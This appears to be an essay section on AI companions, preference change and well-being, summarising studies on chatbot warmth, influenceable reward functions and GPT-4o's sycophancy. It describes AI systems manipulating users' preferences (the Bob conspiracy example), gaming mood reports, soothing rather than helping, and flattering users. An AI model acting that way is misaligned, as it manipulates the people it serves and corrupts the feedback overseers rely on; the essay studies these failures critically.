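Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, provide one of the few direct tests of miswanting in AI use. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to one. The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching YouTube. Another experiment in the paper found that the relief recurred over a week. Unexpectedly, people underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Someone who avoids a companion chatbot because they expect nothing from it is failing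 to want something that would make them feel better, at least in the short term.

Longer trials are less encouraging. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

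Users grew more attached even as the appeal faded. Those with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and after the month they were more interested in having an AI companion in future. The warmer versions improved mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but this benefit shrank too. Over the month, the warmer versions made no detectable difference to emotional health or loneliness. The most appealing version was only moderately warm, so a developer could not have made the chatbot more popular simply by making it warmer.

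Kirk and colleagues describe 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They use "wanting" to mean attachment, measured by sadness at parting, rather than a prediction of liking. A person can miss a chatbot without expecting to enjoy it, as a smoker can crave a cigarette they know they won't enjoy, so the 23% are not all miswanting. The trial is better evidence that developers could make a mistake by relying on first-session ratings, which overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

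*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. Researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because it was associated with less human contact. But people may turn to chatbots because their friendships are failing, and most of the original group never answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted statistically for the dropouts, which helps only if their model of who dropped out is right.

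These findings can all be true. A conversation with an AI companion may relieve loneliness for an evening, as De Freitas and colleagues found, and still leave the person no less lonely a month later. A defender of lived experience would count each relieved evening as a real gain and ask what the conversation displaced. The companion may be worth having if it replaces an hour of television, but probably not if it replaces time with a friend.

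### A forecast that makes itself true

In the four-week trial, the chatbot changed what people wanted from chatbots. This is a particular problem for a system that aims at informed preferences, because it can influence the preferences it has to predict. Suppose Mira's assistant predicts that she would prefer job B if she knew more. It then spends weeks telling her about B's friendly staff and A's long commute, and she comes to prefer B. A developer who compared the prediction with her final preference would record a success, but the assistant might have led her to prefer A by describing A's interesting projects instead.

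Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each action a system takes can change the person's state of mind as well as the world, and the person scores the same action differently in different states. A standard model instead uses one fixed reward function to score everything the system does.

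In their simplest case, a system decides in each round whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total after n rounds is

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

The system breaks even after two rounds and has scored 800 after ten. So a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him whenever it looks more than two rounds ahead. Other scoring rules give different results.

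| Whose judgment counts | If Bob starts as a sceptic | If Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, given more than two rounds | Keeps him a believer |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps him a believer, even if he later changes his mind |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even with only one round | Keeps him a believer |

Informed preference falls under another rule, in which one privileged version of Bob judges everything. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition under the same rule. The rule works if developers choose the right version of Bob, but they can't identify that version from the mathematics alone. The same numbers would fit a case of good teaching, in which the videos were piano lessons that Bob hated at first and later loved.

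Choosing one version does not guarantee that the person will be content with the result either. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike being one. If a system helps him achieve this ambition, he will later wish it hadn't. They also consider a rule that the system should act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to no action. In Bob's case, this rule prevents the system from acting.

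These worked examples are hypothetical. Experiments support two parts of the failure, since the companion trial changed what people wanted and Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate. But neither experiment shows that a system trained to serve informed preferences would reshape people to fit its forecasts.

Defenders of informed preferences can answer that a wish formed from selected facts isn't informed, so the assistant that talked Mira into B has failed by its own standard. That is true by definition, but it is useful only if developers can detect when an assistant has been selective with the facts. They could record the assistant's prediction in advance and compare it with what similar people want after learning the facts from someone else.

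Two proposals from 2026 would manage preference change itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI will shape people's wants whatever developers intend, so the aim should be to keep that influence within acceptable limits. Changes in a person's values should be coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, survive the person's own reflection, and come about without manipulation. They should also leave the person able to act when the future is uncertain. These conditions would rule out Bob's conversion and might allow the piano lessons, though any convert who is content with the new values would meet the reflection condition.

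The opposite danger is an assistant that holds people to values they would otherwise outgrow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates assistants that keep a record of their user's values, update it gradually and draw the user back towards it. In a simplified version of the model, suppose that experience alone would move Mira's values a tenth of the remaining distance each month towards ones that suit her new circumstances. After ten months she would be 65% of the way there. If an assistant also closed half the gap between her values and its record each month, and updated the record by only a tenth of that gap, she would be about 25% of the way there, because the record would still mostly reflect her old values.

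So it matters which self's informed preference counts. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. This would avoid both freezing Mira's values and letting her future self decide everything. But someone still has to set the weights, and Bykvist's problem of choices that determine later preferences remains. While a decision is open, there is a practical case for giving the present self the final say, because she is the only one an assistant can ask, though her future selves' preferences can still count as evidence.

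### Better reports and better feelings

A system rewarded for lived happiness could fail in three ways, though these are so far mainly predictions. First, it could improve people's reports without improving their feelings. If Mira's assistant chose when to ask about her mood, it might learn to ask on Friday evenings, or to mention that most people answer 8. The closest experimental evidence comes from the simulated users who rewarded deception, since a happiness score is also feedback that a system can influence. Hedonists can condemn this as firmly as anyone, because their target is the feeling. They would want someone other than the assistant to collect the reports, at times it can't predict.

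A system that maximizes people's future satisfaction could also lower their expectations. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for fast food. The assistant might learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to change, in which case she would keep eating badly and be sincerely satisfied.

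Ibrahim and colleagues found something like this in reverse. Users of the flattering chatbot grew less satisfied with their social lives without spending any less time with people. The best statistical explanation was that the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as their friends did. If a higher standard of comparison can lower satisfaction, a lower one could presumably raise it, though the study did not test that.

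A hedonist may say that if Alice feels better for the rest of her life, she has gained. If she becomes ill, the later suffering will lower the total, and a system that looks far enough ahead will take it into account. Looking further ahead does fix some failures, such as Carroll and colleagues' example of clickbait, which attracts users today but loses a platform their trust later. But in Bob's case looking further ahead causes the failure, because the system has a reason to convert him only if it looks several rounds ahead.

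The third possibility is to produce pleasant feelings directly, with a drug or something like Nozick's experience machine. A hedonist can object to versions that wear off or damage people's health, but can't call the method itself cheating, because the feelings are real. If a version had neither fault, a hedonist would have to accept it or admit that something besides feeling matters. *Positive Alignment* takes the second position and warns against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximize, because people should shape their own lives.

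### Standards that nobody tests

Written role standards can also fail simply because training and testing don't enforce them, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its GPT-4o update. The standard had little effect because OpenAI rewarded approval during training and didn't test for flattery before release. Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap in a model trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. The model sometimes preferred answers more likely to distort a user's beliefs or choices.

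Defenders of role standards can point out that the standard helped OpenAI recognize its mistake. The update looked like an improvement when judged by approval alone, and by that measure OpenAI would have had no reason to withdraw it while users still liked it. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users in trials are pleased.
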